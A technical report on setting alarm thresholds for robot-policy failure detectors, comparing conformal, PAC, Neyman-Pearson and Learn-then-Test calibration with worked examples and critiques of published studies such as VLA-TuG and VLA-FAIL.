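For the 20% target, the threshold is 0.47, and the realized false-alarm rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 20% and a 15% chance of exceeding 30%. The plain quantile gives this same threshold for a 10% target. The realized rate then has a 74% chance of exceeding 10%, about twice the chance with the correct threshold.

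The ten scores can't show whether 0.74 is a safe threshold. The gap between 0.47 and 0.74 could mean that successes rarely score as high as 0.74. It could also mean that the task has an uncommon kind of success, such as a fumble followed by a recovery, which can peak anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and that the ten rollouts happened to include one. The 35% is how often the realized rate exceeds the target over many calibration sets. For this set, the realized rate is a fixed number that the operator doesn't know.

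The realized false-alarm rate of a functional band follows the same distribution, with the size of group B in place of n. With 14 rollouts in group B and a 10% target, the realized rate has a 23% chance of exceeding 10%.

### Dependent rollouts and changed conditions

The Beta law assumes that the calibration rollouts are independent and come from the same conditions as the future ones. Ramos and colleagues measure how much the law changes when either assumption fails, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that the average coverage can differ from k/(n + 1) by at most this distance. Dependence among the calibration scores changes the distribution of the threshold's rank, while a shift in the test conditions changes each realized rate without affecting that distribution.

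Repeating starting positions can make a robot's runs dependent. Suppose an operator places the object in nine positions, runs the robot twice from each, and obtains 18 successes. If the runs were independent, a threshold set at the highest peak score would have a 15% chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 10%. In the extreme case where both runs from a position always reach the same peak score, the operator has only nine independent scores, and the chance is 39%. Running the robot once from each of 18 different positions would have been better.

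A modest shift in conditions can move the realized false-alarm rate further from the target. Suppose the peak scores of successes follow a normal distribution, and a lighting change after calibration raises them all by half a standard deviation. A threshold that flagged 10% of successes before the change would then flag about 22%. With 19 calibration successes, the chance that the realized rate exceeds 10% rises from 42% to 84%.

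### What a finite test set adds

An experimenter can only estimate the realized rate, by running N further successful rollouts and reporting the share that the detector flags. For a threshold with realized rate r, the number of flagged rollouts is binomial with N trials and probability r. Because r itself follows the Beta law across calibration sets, the overall distribution of the number flagged is beta-binomial.

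A counting argument leads to the same result. Arrange all n + N successes from the highest peak score to the lowest, marking each as calibration or test. If the rollouts are exchangeable, every arrangement of the marks is equally likely. The detector flags j test rollouts when exactly j of them come before the m-th calibration rollout in the line, so

P(j flagged) = C(j + m − 1, j) × C(N − j + n − m, N − j) / C(N + n, N).

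*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that this law is exact for exchangeable data, and that the measured rate converges to a Beta-distributed value as the test set grows. The test and calibration rollouts therefore need to be exchangeable with each other, but not independent.

The standard deviation of the measured rate is approximately √(μ(1 − μ)(1/n + 1/N)), so a small test set adds as much noise as an equally small calibration set. With 19 calibration successes, 20 test successes and a 10% target, the standard deviation is 9.3 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the realized rate alone. A correctly calibrated detector will flag at least 4 of the 20 test successes in 19% of such experiments and none in 23%.

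The test sets in robot papers are often smaller than that. Xu and colleagues' green-towel experiment had ten calibration rollouts and six successful test rollouts. With samples of that size, a band with the corrected rank and a 10% target would flag two or more of the six successes in one experiment out of eight, even if conditions did not change. The measured false-alarm rate in those cases would be at least 33%.

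A small test can also make a threshold look better than it is. A threshold with a realized false-alarm rate of 20% has a 21% chance of flagging no more than 2 of 20 successful test rollouts, and so appearing to meet a 10% target.

### Telling bad luck from a broken assumption

If a published false-alarm rate is above its target, a reader can use n, N, the target and the number of false alarms to check whether chance alone would explain it. The reader adds up the beta-binomial probabilities of the reported number of false alarms and of every larger number. If the total is, say, 15%, the result is unremarkable. If it is well below 1%, the rollouts were probably not exchangeable, or the experimenters calculated the threshold wrongly.

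The 10% target is a ceiling on the average false-alarm rate across thresholds, not on the rate for each threshold, so testing a result against a plain binomial distribution with a rate of 10% is a common mistake. Suppose the threshold is set from 19 calibration successes and the detector flags 6 of 20 test successes. The binomial probability of six or more flags is 1.1%, which looks like a clear violation. The beta-binomial probability is 5.3%, which is only suspicious. For eight or more flags, the beta-binomial probability falls to 1.2%.

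*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends checking the procedure by repeated sampling. The experimenter stores all the scores, shuffles them, splits them into calibration and test sets, sets the threshold on the first and measures the false-alarm rate on the second. The shuffle and the steps after it are repeated many times, preferably at least 100. The average rate should be close to the target, or more exactly to m/(n + 1), and the tutorial gives formulas for how far it may deviate when the procedure is working correctly.

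This check finds coding mistakes, such as a missing + 1, but not a change of conditions, because shuffling mixes the old and new rollouts and so makes the calibration and test sets exchangeable. If an operator calibrated on Monday and tested on Friday under different lights, shuffling would mix the two days' rollouts, and the average false-alarm rate would still be close to the target.

The operator can detect the change by comparing the rate from the real Monday–Friday split with the rates from the shuffled splits. If only 1 in 200 shuffles gives a rate at least as high as the real one, the difference between the days is unlikely to be luck. When there are no ties, the shuffled results follow the beta-binomial law exactly, so the operator can use the formula instead of shuffling.

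### A published case: 57% to 71% of runs on target

Podolinsky and colleagues applied the rank rule to peak scores from their detector, VLA-TuG, in 14 simulated runs at seven target false-alarm rates. On fresh episodes of the tasks used in calibration, the measured rate was at or below the target in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the target. A stricter calibration method met its targets in every run where it returned a threshold, and they argue that methods like the rank rule can give "a false sense of safety".

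Each run had between 66 and 90 calibration successes. It should have had a similar number of test successes, because the test episodes were the other half of the same random split. In the table below, the "Beta law" columns are calculated assuming 78 successes in each half, and the "measured" columns come from the paper.

| Target | Mean rate, Beta law | Mean rate, measured | Spread, Beta law | Spread, measured | Chance of meeting target | Runs that met it |
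|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 9.3% | 4.5 | 4.4 | 61% | 8 of 14 |
| 15% | 13.9% | 14.2% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 59% | 8 of 14 |
| 20% | 19.0% | 19.2% | 6.2 | 7.2 | 58% | 8 of 14 |
| 25% | 24.1% | 25.1% | 6.8 | 8.1 | 57% | 8 of 14 |
| 30% | 29.1% | 28.6% | 7.2 | 7.9 | 57% | 8 of 14 |
| 40% | 39.2% | 37.6% | 7.7 | 6.2 | 56% | 9 of 14 |
| 50% | 49.4% | 46.1% | 7.9 | 6.2 | 56% | 10 of 14 |

The chance of meeting the target is slightly above one half. When the calibration and test halves are the same size, fewer than m test successes cross the threshold exactly when the m-th highest test score is lower than the m-th highest calibration score, which by symmetry happens half the time. Depending on how the target is rounded, a run with exactly m false alarms may also meet it, which adds 6 to 12 percentage points. For calibration sets of 66 to 90, the chance is therefore between 50% and 62%, or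 about 7 to 9 runs out of 14.

The results fit this closely. If the runs were independent, the number meeting a target would have a standard deviation of about two, so even 10 of 14 is not unusual. The agreement across seven targets is weaker evidence than it may appear, because all seven use the same scores and the runs share many episodes. Still, nothing in the seen-task results suggests that the rank rule failed. It kept the average false-alarm rate near or below the target, which is all a marginal guarantee covers.

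Podolinsky and colleagues' criticism is fair for an operator with only one calibration set, who may well read "10% false alarms, guaranteed" as a statement about their own robot. That reading is wrong nearly half the time. But the hold rates are a poor reason to suspect the scores or the code, and ten times as many calibration successes would not improve those rates much.

On unseen tasks, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Only 3 of the 14 runs met the 20% target, and none met targets of 30% or above. If the runs were independent and exchangeability held, three or fewer would meet the 20% target about 1% of the time. The average false-alarm rate at that target, the 37.2% given earlier, was about 18 points above what the law gives. That gap would be about six standard errors even if the runs overlapped so much that they were equivalent to only four independent ones.

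The number of runs that meet the target can also look normal when an assumption is broken. Half the runs on unseen tasks met a 10% target, hardly fewer than on seen tasks. However, the average false-alarm rate was 15.6% instead of 9.3%, and the spread was 12.3 points, almost three times what the law predicts for test sets of this size. This spread suggests that the old threshold was much too low for some of the held-out tasks and adequate or too high for others. Readers can't detect this from how often the target held, so they also need each run's measured false-alarm rate, n and N.

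## Obtaining a guarantee for the calibration set in hand

The conformal threshold for a 10% target exceeds that target for roughly four calibration sets in ten, because its guarantee covers only the average over many sets. An operator who will use one threshold for months needs a guarantee about that threshold. This requires more successful rollouts or a higher threshold, and the operator can calculate how many or how high before collecting any rollouts.

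### A promise with two parameters

A training-conditional guarantee is also called a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". It adds a second parameter to the target rate α: the confidence parameter δ, which is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set whose threshold breaks the target. A calibration method has the guarantee if, whatever the distribution of the scores,

P(realized false-alarm rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

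where the probability is over draws of the calibration successes. Vovk calls this (ε, δ)-validity, with ε in place of α.

The marginal guarantee combines two kinds of luck, in the calibration set and in the next rollout, into a single probability. The PAC guarantee keeps them apart: δ covers the calibration set and α covers the rollouts that follow. With α = δ = 0.1, an operator could put the two promises like this:

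- Marginal: "If we recalibrated many times with fresh successes, the false-alarm rate would average 10% or less."
- PAC: "If we recalibrated many times with fresh successes, at least nine thresholds in ten would have a false-alarm rate of 10% or less."

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) offers both guarantees for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. It describes the PAC version as holding with high confidence "given the current calibration set". This wording is easy to misread, because the 90% is the method's success rate over many calibration sets, not the probability that one particular threshold is valid.

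In the earlier example of 100 separately calibrated tasks, a PAC rule with δ = 0.1 would leave at most about ten tasks above the target, instead of 39. However, the rule needs more than nine successes per task.

### Why the highest of 22 scores is enough

A threshold meets a 10% target if and only if it is at or above the cut-off that exactly 10% of all future successes will exceed. The operator doesn't know where this cut-off lies.

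If the operator sets the threshold at the highest of n calibration successes' peak scores, the threshold falls below the cut-off only when all n scores do. Each success has a 90% chance of peaking below the cut-off, so if the rollouts are independent, all n do with probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability is 39% for 9 successes, 12% for 20 and 9.8% for 22. With 22 successes, a threshold at the highest score therefore meets a 10% target with at least 90% confidence.

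For any target, the highest score fails with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The minimum is 22 successes for α = δ = 0.1, 29 for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and 59 for α = δ = 0.05. The approximation ln(1/δ)/α slightly overestimates this minimum and is about 2.3/α for 90% confidence and 3/α for 95%.

A stricter δ raises the minimum calibration set size much less than a stricter α does. At a 10% target, raising the confidence from 90% to 99% increases the minimum from 22 to 44. Lowering the target from 10% to 1% at 90% confidence increases it from 22 to 230.

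With 22 successful rollouts, the conformal rule for a 10% target sets the threshold at the second-highest score, which leaves a 34% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. Using the highest score instead reduces that chance to 9.8%.

### Lower ranks

With more successes, the operator can afford a lower threshold. The m-th highest score fails only if fewer than m calibration scores lie above the cut-off. The chance of that is the binomial sum from the Beta law, with the target α in place of x:

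Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to m − 1.

The next table gives the smallest n for which each rank works.

| Target (α) | δ | Highest score | Second highest | Third highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 11 | 18 | 25 |
| 20% | 5% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 10% | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 10% | 5% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

For α = δ = 0.1, the threshold is the highest score when there are 22 to 37 successes. Over that range, the chance that the guarantee fails drops from 9.8% to 2.0%. At 38 successes, the threshold moves down to the second-highest score, and the chance rises to 9.5%.

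### The rule as an algorithm

The inputs are the peak scores of n calibration successes, the target α and the confidence parameter δ. The operator fixes α and δ before seeing any scores.

1. Compute (1 − α)ⁿ. If it is greater than δ, return no threshold and report how many more successes the target needs.
2. Otherwise, start at m = 1 and compute the binomial sum for m + 1. If it is at most δ, increase m by 1 and repeat this step.
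3. Return the m-th highest peak score. The detector raises an alarm when the failure score goes above it.

With 40 successes and α = δ = 0.1, the sums are 1.5% for the highest score, 8.0% for the second highest and 22.3% for the third. The rule returns the second highest because it is the lowest score whose sum does not exceed δ. With ten successes, even the highest score has a sum of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the rule abstains.

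For a functional band, n is the size of group B, the successful rollouts that set the band's width. A 10% target at δ = 0.1 needs 22 rollouts in group B, or about 32 in all if 30% are used to compute the mean curve.

### What a fixed number of successes can certify

An operator who can't collect more rollouts can instead fix n, the rank and δ, and solve for the lowest upper bound on the false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, that bound is 1 − δ^(1/n).

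In the example with ten peak scores, an operator who sets the threshold at the highest score, 0.74, can say with 90% confidence (δ = 0.1) that it will flag at most 20.6% of future successes. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound rises to 25.9%. Lowering the threshold to the second-highest score, 0.47, raises the 90% confidence bound to 33.7%. The conformal rule attaches a 10% target to the 0.74 threshold, and both that target and the 20.6% bound are correct.

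| Successes (n) | Highest score, δ = 0.1 | Highest score, δ = 0.05 | Second highest, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.9% | 45.1% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 25.9% | 33.7% |
| 20 | 10.9% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| 30 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The FAIL-Detect experiments on the real robot had 13 and 10 successes in group B, enough to certify rates of 16% and 21% at δ = 0.1. The SAFECAST policies had 14 and 19 on the real robot, enough for 15% and 11%. None of these calibration sets could have certified a 10% rate with 90% confidence, regardless of how the researchers picked a rank.

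The same calculation applies to a conformal threshold already in use. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, calibrating on 9, 19, 49 or 99 successful rollouts guarantees a rate of at most about 23%, 19%, 16% or 14%, respectively, at δ = 0.1.

An operator who compares certified rates for several thresholds before choosing one has to divide δ by the number of candidates to keep the same overall confidence. Each rate can fail with probability up to δ, so the chance that the chosen one fails can be higher than δ. To choose freely between thresholds of 0.74 and 0.47 with 90% overall confidence, the operator has to calculate both rates at δ = 0.05, which gives 25.9% and 39.4%.

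Vovk points out that this guarantee closely resembles the hold-out estimate, the usual way of bounding a classifier's error rate from a test set. If a threshold fixed in advance flags none of ten new successes, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 90% confidence is also 20.6%. So an operator can test an old threshold directly. If it flags none of 22 successes on the new task, it meets a 10% target at δ = 0.1 without recalibration. It may still be higher than necessary, since a threshold set at the highest of the 22 scores would also meet the target.

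### Hoeffding-type corrections

Some papers derive a PAC guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent outcomes is likely to be from its expected value. The formula is simple, but it does not account for rare events varying less than common ones, so the bound is looser than necessary when the target rate is low.

When the threshold is the highest score, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the guarantee fails by exp(−2nα²). Getting this bound below 0.1 with α = 0.1 requires 116 successes, compared with 22 for the exact rule. For α = δ = 0.05, it requires 600 instead of 59. With 116 successes and α = δ = 0.1, the exact rule allows a threshold as low as the eighth-highest score.

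Vovk gives both a version based on Hoeffding's inequality and an exact version, which is the binomial rule described above. The Hoeffding version runs the ordinary conformal rule at a reduced target, α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For α = δ = 0.1, it needs at least 135 successes to produce a finite threshold. With 135, that threshold is the highest score, whereas the exact rule would allow the ninth highest. Vovk also mentions a sharper inequality for small targets, which needs 78 successes by the same calculation.

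Vovk concludes that with a small training set one must settle for the average guarantee. For a 10% target, this is true with nine successes, but with 22 the exact rule already gives a guarantee for the calibration set in hand.

### Tolerance limits and the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

In the theory of tolerance regions, the rule is a one-sided tolerance limit, a value computed from a sample so that, with stated confidence, a stated share of the population falls below it. Vovk credits the simplest kind to Wilks's 1941 paper on the sample sizes needed to set such limits. The marginal guarantee corresponds to what classical statistics calls an expectation tolerance region, which covers a share 1 − α of the population on average. The PAC guarantee corresponds to a region that covers at least that share with probability 1 − δ. Wilks worked with single measurements, and in Vovk's account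 the conformal version applies the same limits to the scores of a fixed, trained model.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, also derived the rule, starting from Neyman-Pearson classification, which applies when one kind of error matters more than the other. The user caps the more important error, called type I, and makes the other, type II, as small as possible. For a failure detector calibrated on successes, a false alarm is the type I error and a missed failure is the type II error.

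They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that outputs a score. The method trains the classifier on part of the data, scores a held-out sample from the protected class, and picks the lowest rank k whose binomial sum is at most δ. This is the algorithm above with the ranks counted from the bottom. Their proof also uses the cut-off argument, since the threshold is too low exactly when at least k of the n scores fall below the cut-off.

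In a simulation, Tong and colleagues drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each from two overlapping bell curves. Choosing the lowest threshold whose measured type I error was at most 5% kept the true error below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which averages the measured error over five subsets of the data, did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept the true error below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets. Each dataset had about 500 points from the protected class, so the first two methods, like the conformal rule, did not fail for lack of data.

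The umbrella algorithm also trains the classifier, so by default it holds out half of the protected class for setting the threshold. An operator whose detector is already trained can use every new success for the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the minimum sample size applies only to the held-out data, not to the data used to train the scorer. Reusing training data to set the threshold is riskier. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that, among distribution-free methods, only split conformal prediction, which calibrates on held-out data, had a finite-sample result of this kind.

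Two printed errors could mislead somebody who copies the method. Tong and colleagues give a minimum of 45 for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and 29 for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, but their formula gives 29 for the first pair and 45 for the second. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reprints the algorithm with defaults of α = δ = 0.1, but its loop starts at the highest score and stops at the first rank that passes. If any rank passes, the highest does, so the loop stops there and returns a threshold that is valid but higher than it needs to be. At these defaults, with 65 successes, the correct loop would choose the fourth-highest score.

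Tong and colleagues also propose splitting the data several times and combining the resulting classifiers by vote. They prove the guarantee only for a single split and use simulations to support the voting method.

### A 2025 correction for small datasets

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, address the same problem in engineering. Their models replace slow simulations, for example to predict stress in an aircraft part, and each region of the aircraft may have only a few calibration points. They argue that the average guarantee loses its relevance with so few points.

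Their method keeps the conformal procedure and changes only the rank of the score used as the threshold. The user sets a minimum coverage (1 − α here) and a confidence level (1 − δ), and the software searches the Beta distribution for the lowest rank that satisfies both. This is Vovk's exact rule, since the Beta and binomial forms are equivalent. The paper presents the guarantee as new, however, and cites neither his 2012 paper nor Wilks. The paper mainly contributes the explanation and a free Python tool that works with common conformal prediction libraries.

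The tests use simulated prediction errors drawn from a folded normal distribution, with calibration sets of 1,000 and 100 points and a target of at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. With 100 points, the ordinary conformal rule gave less than 90% coverage about 46% of the time and less than 86% about 10% of the time. The corrected rule shifted the whole distribution of coverage upwards. The binomial formula sets its threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores, while the conformal rule uses the tenth-highest. With 1,000 points, the corrected rule uses about the 85th-highest score instead of the 100th, so the two rules get closer as the calibration set grows.

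These tests confirm the formula on data that satisfy its assumptions exactly. They don't show how it performs on real measurements, or with the few dozen points that a robot task supplies. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues say that the guarantee stays relevant whatever the size of the calibration set, but at their settings no rank works with fewer than 29 points. With a smaller set, the user has to accept lower coverage or lower confidence, both of which they discuss as ways to get narrower predictions.

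The central equation, as printed, sets the chance of falling short of the minimum coverage to 1 − δ instead of δ. A reimplementation that follows it would choose a threshold that falls short 95% of the time. The appendix has the correct version, and the plotted results are consistent with it.

### Averaging over starting conditions

A certified false-alarm rate of 10% is an average over all the successful rollouts of a task. If the rate is 3% for the 80% of rollouts that begin with the object in easy reach and 38% for the 20% that begin with it near the edge of the table, the overall rate is 10% and the guarantee holds. But someone who always places the object near the edge will get the 38% rate and find the detector nearly useless.

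Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured such a gap. He calibrated two camera-based fire detectors to miss at most 5% of images containing fire or smoke. This reverses the roles of the two errors, but the rank rule is the same. Averaged over 200 random splits, both detectors met the target overall because they missed fewer of the easier images, but they missed 8.2% and 8.6% of the images that contained only smoke. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the shortfall came where an early warning matters most. His thresholds have the marginal guarantee, but a PAC guarantee would allow the same gap because it also covers the class as a whole.

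No method can remove the problem entirely. Vovk proved that if conditions vary continuously, a method that guarantees its error rate at every condition must usually give an answer too wide to be useful. Conditions that recur exactly are an exception. If a fixture always holds the part in one of three positions, an operator can calibrate each position separately, using a full set of successful rollouts for each.

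*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee, which bounds the share of conditions under which a predictor does badly. The paper writes δ for this share, but this report uses β to distinguish it from the chance of an unlucky calibration set. The simplest bound uses Markov's inequality. For false alarms, if the overall rate is at most α, then at most a share β of successful rollouts begin under conditions where the rate exceeds α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, at most 20% of successful rollouts begin under conditions where the detector flags more than half of successes. If more than 20% did, those rollouts alone would push the overall rate above 10%.

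Colombo gives a version for a single calibration set, but it relies on Hoeffding's inequality. With 30 successes and a margin of 10 percentage points, it allows a 55% chance of an unlucky set, so it ensures only 45% confidence. The exact rule gives a stronger guarantee. If 22 successes are enough to certify a 10% rate with 90% confidence, the Markov argument applies directly to that threshold, and the 20% statement holds with the same confidence.

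A bound of one half is still weak. Colombo's second bound, from Cantelli's inequality, can be tighter if the false-alarm rate varies little between starting conditions. If the standard deviation of that rate were 10 percentage points, at most 20% of successful rollouts would begin in conditions where it exceeds 30%. Without an estimate of the variation, the second bound is never better than Markov's wherever Markov's is below one. Colombo estimates the variation on four standard datasets, none from robotics, using the nearest neighbours of each data point, and his plotted bounds assume that the estimate is exact. An operator with a few dozen rollouts has too few neighbours to estimate the variation this way and would do better to look at which starting conditions produced the highest scores.

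### Dependence, changed conditions and missed failures

Like the Beta law, the PAC rule assumes that the calibration successes are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones. Tong and colleagues call this assumption a limitation and leave dependent data to later work. If 22 successes come from 11 starting positions, each run twice with identical peaks, the chance of exceeding a 10% target is 31% instead of 9.8%.

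Under the earlier lighting change, which raised all peak scores by half a standard deviation, a threshold set at the highest of 22 calibration scores would have a 43% chance of missing the target. A smaller δ adds some margin, but δ covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set, so an operator who expects the lighting to vary should vary it during calibration.

Like the marginal guarantee, the PAC guarantee does not ensure that the detector catches failures, and even an infinite threshold satisfies it. Tong and colleagues note that no one can guarantee a low type II error without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Their algorithm picks the lowest rank that keeps the PAC guarantee. This rank misses the fewest failures of any that qualify, but it may still miss most of them.

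## What a cautious threshold costs in missed failures

A cautious threshold can leave a good detector catching few failures, and the loss can be estimated roughly from the detector's ROC-AUC. In the earlier bell-curve model, SAFE's seen-task ROC-AUC of 86.8 gave a detection rate of 62% at a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10% with 90% confidence, the PAC rule sets the threshold at the highest score from 22 successful rollouts, which lowers the median detection rate to 39%. With 100 successes, the rule allows the sixth-highest score, and the median detection rate is 50%. At SAFE's unseen-task ROC-AUC of 64.2, using the highest of 22 scores lowers the detection rate from 22% to 9%.

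The detection rate also depends heavily on chance, because the highest of 22 scores varies so much between calibration sets. In the same model with an ROC-AUC of 86.8, nine in ten calibration sets would give a detection rate between 11% and 67%, even though the robot, task and detector stay the same.

### One odd success can silence the detector

Real scores may not follow a bell curve. Suppose that in 3% of successful rollouts the robot fumbles, recovers and reaches a higher peak score than any failure does. A lower threshold could flag only those 3% of successes and still catch most failures, which would meet a 10% false-alarm target. But there is a 49% chance that at least one such rollout is among 22 calibration successes. If so, its score becomes the threshold, and the detector never raises an alarm on a failure.

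More successes help mainly because the threshold can be set at a lower-ranked score. With 38 successes, the threshold is the second-highest score, so it takes two odd rollouts to silence the detector, and the chance of that happening falls to 32%. It is 20% with 52 successes and 8% with 100. Dropping the odd rollouts by hand would invalidate the guarantee.

### Twenty calibration successes on a real robot

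In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) calibrated a detector under nearly these conditions. The detector needs no failure data and combines two scores. The feature score measures how far the VLA's final-layer state lies from the states seen in training. The consistency score measures how much successive action plans differ where they overlap, smoothed over time. The detector raises an alarm if either score crosses its own constant threshold.

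They tested it on six real-robot tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. Most combinations had roughly 80 rollouts, many of them from deliberately altered setups, and success rates ranged from 21% to 72%. For each combination, they drew 20 successful rollouts at random for calibration and tested on the rest. The target was 5% for each score, so the rank rule set each threshold at the highest of the 20 peak scores.

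The table shows the share of failures detected with each score alone and with both combined, and the share of successes that the combined detector flagged. It omits π0.5 on the cups task because the printed figures are identical to those for X-VLA, probably through a copying error.

| Task | Policy | Consistency score | Feature score | Combined | False alarms, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
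| Stack blocks | X-VLA | 47% | 7% | 52% | 0% |
| Stack blocks | π0.5 | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
| Fill a drawer | X-VLA | 40% | 96% | 96% | 7% |
| Fill a drawer | π0.5 | 50% | 61% | 69% | 33% |
| Nest cups | X-VLA | 94% | 44% | 96% | 8% |
| Toy kitchen | X-VLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Toy kitchen | π0.5 | 89% | 1% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T-shapes | X-VLA | 89% | 87% | 89% | 0% |
| Stack T-shapes | π0.5 | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
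| Load a mixer | X-VLA | 90% | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| Load a mixer | π0.5 | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

Seligmann and colleagues warn that with so few rollouts and such a low target, a single outlier in the calibration set can raise the threshold enough to cause low recall (the share of failures detected). This seems to have happened on the mixer task with π0.5. The consistency score ranked rollouts well there, with an average precision (the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over all thresholds) of 0.85, compared with 0.36 for a random score. But the threshold caught only 17% of failures and flagged none of about 31 test successes, which suggests that a lower threshold would have done better.

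Outliers cannot explain every low detection rate. In simulation, with 100 calibration successes, the rank rule would use the fifth-highest score, but the feature score still caught only 20% to 44% of π0.5's failures, while it caught all of X-VLA's. Some of the real-robot results also rest on little data. After calibration, only about two successful rollouts remained to test X-VLA on the T-shapes, so its 0% false-alarm rate is weak evidence.

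The opposite problem occurred on the drawer task with π0.5, where the consistency score, used alone, flagged 25% of successes even though the calibration and test rollouts came from the same pool. If the threshold is the highest of 20 calibration scores, the chance of a realized false-alarm rate above 25% is only 0.3%. If it is the second-highest, which the plain quantile would return, the chance is 2.4%. The code may therefore have used the plain quantile, but so many combinations were tested that the 25% rate could also be luck. Seligmann and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for their detector.

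With a 10% target and 20 successes, the rank rule would have used the second-highest score, so a single outlier could not have determined the threshold.

### What labelled failures add

An operator can use failed rollouts of the same task to check whether a threshold is too high to be useful. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among 22 successful rollouts, then runs the detector on 20 failed ones, and it catches 14. Because the failures weren't used to set the threshold, the number caught follows a binomial distribution, and the detection rate is at least 53% with 90% confidence. If the detector had caught only two, the operator would know before deployment that it was nearly useless at that threshold.

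For their joint guarantee on both error rates, Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes by the failure time, which is when the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. The early-detection rate is the share of failures detected by then.

### Learn-then-Test, step by step

VLA-TuG sets its threshold with a version of Learn-then-Test, a general method by Angelopoulos and colleagues for choosing a model's settings with a statistical guarantee. The method treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis and tests it on the calibration rollouts.

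1. Fix the false-alarm target α, the early-detection target β and the confidence parameter δ, here 0.1.
2. List 181 candidate thresholds between almost 0 and almost 1, from low to high.
3. For each candidate, count the calibration successes that would raise an alarm. Compute the binomial probability of a count that low or lower if the true false-alarm rate were exactly α. This is the p-value for false alarms, and a small one is evidence that the true rate is below α.
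4. Count the calibration failures that the candidate would miss or catch late, and compute a p-value in the same way with 1 − β in place of α.
5. Keep the larger of the two p-values, since a candidate has to meet both targets.
6. Choose 40 starting points in the list. From each, walk towards higher thresholds and accept candidates as long as their p-value is at most δ/40, or 0.0025. Stop the walk at the first candidate that fails.
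7. From all accepted candidates, pick the one that caught the most calibration failures early. If no candidate passed, return no threshold.

With probability at least 90%, every accepted threshold meets both targets. In each walk, the first threshold that misses a target has at most a 0.25% chance of being accepted, so the chance that any of the 40 walks accepts such a threshold is at most 10%.

A single walk would allow the full 10%, but it would need a good starting point. Thresholds near the bottom of the list cause too many false alarms and thresholds near the top miss too many failures, so any acceptable ones lie in between. A walk from either end would therefore usually stop at once.

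### The price of 40 starting points

Testing at 0.0025 instead of 0.1 requires many more successful calibration rollouts. For a 10% false-alarm target, even a threshold above the scores of all n successful rollouts passes only if 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.0025, which takes 57 successes. The exact rule for false alarms alone needs 22.

The penalty remains when there are more successes. With 78 calibration successes and a 20% target, the conformal threshold leaves 14 of them above it, and the exact rule at δ = 0.1 leaves 10. Learn-then-Test with 40 starts allows at most 6. At a 10% target it allows none, so the threshold must lie above all 78.

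For this pair of targets, the search is unnecessary because raising a constant threshold can never raise the false-alarm rate or the early-detection rate. An operator can therefore divide δ in two, use the exact rule on the successes at 0.05 to find the lowest permitted threshold, and then use the failures at 0.05 to compute a lower limit on that threshold's early-detection rate. The false-alarm target and this lower limit hold together with 90% confidence. A 10% false-alarm target then needs 29 successes instead of 57, and with 78 successes, 3 may exceed the threshold instead of none. Podolinsky and colleagues did not test this variant, so its effect on their detector is unknown.

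### VLA-TuG's certified thresholds in simulation

VLA-TuG is a small recurrent network that takes activations from a middle layer of the VLA as input. Unlike SAFE, it trains on failed rollouts only up to the failure time, on the theory that later steps show what failure looks like rather than what leads to it. Google's general-purpose AI model Gemini identified the failure times from video for about one cent per failed episode.

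The calibration tests used GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, on 218 tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO-X. Of the 2,180 rollouts, 1,258 failed. Podolinsky and colleagues held out tasks in three ways: individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, and whole skills, such as stacking. They did three runs for each of the first two kinds and one for each of eight skills, which makes the 14 runs mentioned earlier. They used 65% of the rollouts on seen tasks to train the detector, 15% for validation, 10% to calibrate the threshold and 10% for testing. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures.

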